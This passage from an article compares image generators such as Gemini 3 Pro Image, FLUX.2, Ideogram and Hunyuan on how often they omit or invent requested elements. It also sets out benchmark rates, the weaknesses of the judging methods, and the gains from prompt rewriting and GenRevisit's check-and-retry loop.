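where E is the total weight of the requirements met, P the total penalty for faults, and T the weight of all requirements. One prompt asks for a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels, which earned 44 of 54 points. It lost another 17 for broken geometry, extraneous content and garbled lettering, so its score was (44 − 17)/54, or 50.

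Gemini 3 Pro Image averaged 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The counts of individual errors are more informative because the total mixes omissions with additions.

Ideogram left out 24 requested elements over the 48 pictures, and FLUX.2 left out four. Each picture had four to eight requirements, so Ideogram missed 6% to 13% of them and FLUX.2 missed 1% to 2%. The paper lists only each system's most common errors, so Gemini left out at most seven elements and Hunyuan at most 12. Some of the elements counted as missing were partly there, like the mailbox that didn't look enough like a car.

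The systems rank differently on invented details. The judge recorded 15 for Hunyuan, 12 for Ideogram, 9 for Gemini and at most 7 for FLUX.2. One entry can cover several extra objects in the same picture, and Gemini's nine entries came from at most 19% of its pictures. In a picture of a swimming competition, Gemini drew the four swimmers in the prompt and added more on the deck. The system with the best overall score added details at least as often as it omitted them.

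This evidence is weak because each system made one picture per prompt and scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 48 pictures would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is more than the gap between Gemini and FLUX.2. The 17-point gap between FLUX.2 and Ideogram is less likely to be due to chance.

The method also has weaknesses. GPT-5.4-Pro is given each picture before it writes the list of faults, so a conspicuous, unrequested vase might lead it to write a more specific test for extra objects. The judge belongs to the same model family as the top-scoring generator, and Abdoli and colleagues didn't check its verdicts against human judgments. All three researchers work for the company Perle, which provides the pictures and verdicts on request.

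A count of invented details is also easier to interpret with a baseline. Huang and colleagues study objects that a prompt mentions without requesting. They replace the mention with a blank, generate new pictures and count how often the object still appears, which shows how much of the problem comes from the mention. Similarly, if the vase appears more often when the prompt includes a key than when it doesn't, the model may be drawing the vase in the key's place.

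### The rates side by side

The table gives the year of each test, not of each model. Scores "out of 100" are average ratings or probabilities, and only the percentages are shares of pictures or atoms.

| Year | Model | What was counted | Who judged | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Geometric mean over atoms, GenEval 2 | Judge model | 63.4 out of 100 |
| 2026 | Nano Banana Pro | Pictures meeting every hard requirement, GenOlympiad | Judge model and program | 23.9% |
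| 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | Pictures meeting every hard requirement, GenOlympiad | Judge model and program | 14.9% |
| 2026 | GPT Image 2 | Rating on 56 points, Qwen-Image-Bench, English | Trained judge model | 65.2 out of 100 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Requirements met minus faults, 48 prompts | Judge model | 84.8 out of 100 |
| 2026 | FLUX.2 | Requirements met minus faults, 48 prompts | Judge model | 82.3 out of 100 |
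| 2026 | Ideogram 3.0 | Requirements met minus faults, 48 prompts | Judge model | 65.7 out of 100 |
| 2026 | Hunyuan 3.0 | Requirements met minus faults, 48 prompts | Judge model | 63.3 out of 100 |
| 2026 | FLUX.2 | Missing elements, 48 prompts | Judge model | 4 in 48 pictures |
| 2026 | Ideogram 3.0 | Missing elements, 48 prompts | Judge model | 24 in 48 pictures |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Invented elements, 48 prompts | Judge model | 9 in 48 pictures |
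| 2026 | Hunyuan 3.0 | Invented elements, 48 prompts | Judge model | 15 in 48 pictures |
| 2026 | Infinity-8B | Match with the prompt, InfiHall-Bench | Judge model | 65.8 out of 100 |
| 2025 | Qwen-Image, rewritten prompts | Pictures with every atom right, GenEval 2 | People | 35.8% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Pictures with every atom right, GenEval 2 | People | 31.0% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Atoms right, GenEval 2 | People | 84.4% |
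| 2025 | FLUX.1-dev | Pictures free of the failure tested, FineGRAIN | People | 51.0% |

Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image, scores 23.9 on GenOlympiad and 84.8 on another set of hard prompts. The scores differ mainly because GenOlympiad has harder requirements and gives no credit for a picture that meets most but not all of them.

Despite these differences, the tests give fairly similar results on which errors have become rare. The best models seldom leave out a main object and usually give a single object the right colour. Counts and positions are still wrong in a large minority of cases. Garbled text and broken geometry were the most common faults in all four commercial systems.

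People and hands also remain difficult. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 people inspected 600 pictures from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. A majority found no defect in 154 of them, or 26%. Only 18 of those showed people or hands, while the other 136 showed objects or scenes. Defects included a generally artificial look, which affected half of Imagen's pictures, so the study doesn't give a rate for malformed hands.

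### Rewriting the prompt, or checking and trying again

The rates above mostly describe generators given the user's original prompt. Many systems now rewrite the prompt first, which helps some generators more than others. When GPT-4o rewrote the GenEval 2 prompts, the share of pictures that human checkers judged fully correct rose from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev, from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, and only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

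Scores also depend on which model rewrites the prompt. On GenOlympiad, GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT Image 2.5's strict score from 14.9% to 33.0%, while PromptEnhancer, a smaller model built for rewriting, left it almost unchanged at 15.1%. The largest gain was on prompts that require a calculation, where the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. A language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and put them in the prompt, so the generator only has to draw them. On spatial reasoning, the strict score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so a better description evidently doesn't help much when the generator can't draw what it describes.

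Checking the picture and trying again brings larger gains. Wang and colleagues built GenRevisit, in which a vision-language model plans each step. After every attempt, a judge model checks each atom, and the planner chooses whether to draw a new picture, edit an earlier one or stop. The system can make up to five attempts and averages 2.6.

Qwen-Image-2512 scored 29.0 on GenEval 2 with a single attempt, 39.8 with rewriting and 84.3 with GenRevisit. Scores rose from 66.9 to 90.3 for counts and from 58.1 to 92.5 for positions. The score for verbs rose from 22.1 to 53.9 but remained the lowest of any skill.

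Part of this gain comes from how it was measured. GenRevisit submits the picture with the highest geometric mean, the same measure the benchmark uses, so it benefits from any scoring mistake in that picture's favour. Wang and colleagues also trained the planner on prompts from GenEval 2's training set, and the same loop scored 49.7 before that training. But some of what the planner learned carries over to other generators, since it raised Z-Image-Turbo from 31.0 to 74.4 without further training.

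Correcting one detail can also damage another. Wang and colleagues took 200 cases that were still unsolved after three attempts and allowed two more. The final score averaged 55.2 when the planner could choose which earlier picture to edit, and 50.2 when it always had to edit the latest one. The difference arose partly because the latest edit had sometimes broken something that was already right. GenRevisit detects such damage only if it affects an atom in the prompt. If an edit put the missing key under the chair but also added a vase that the prompt didn't mention, it would still count as a complete success.
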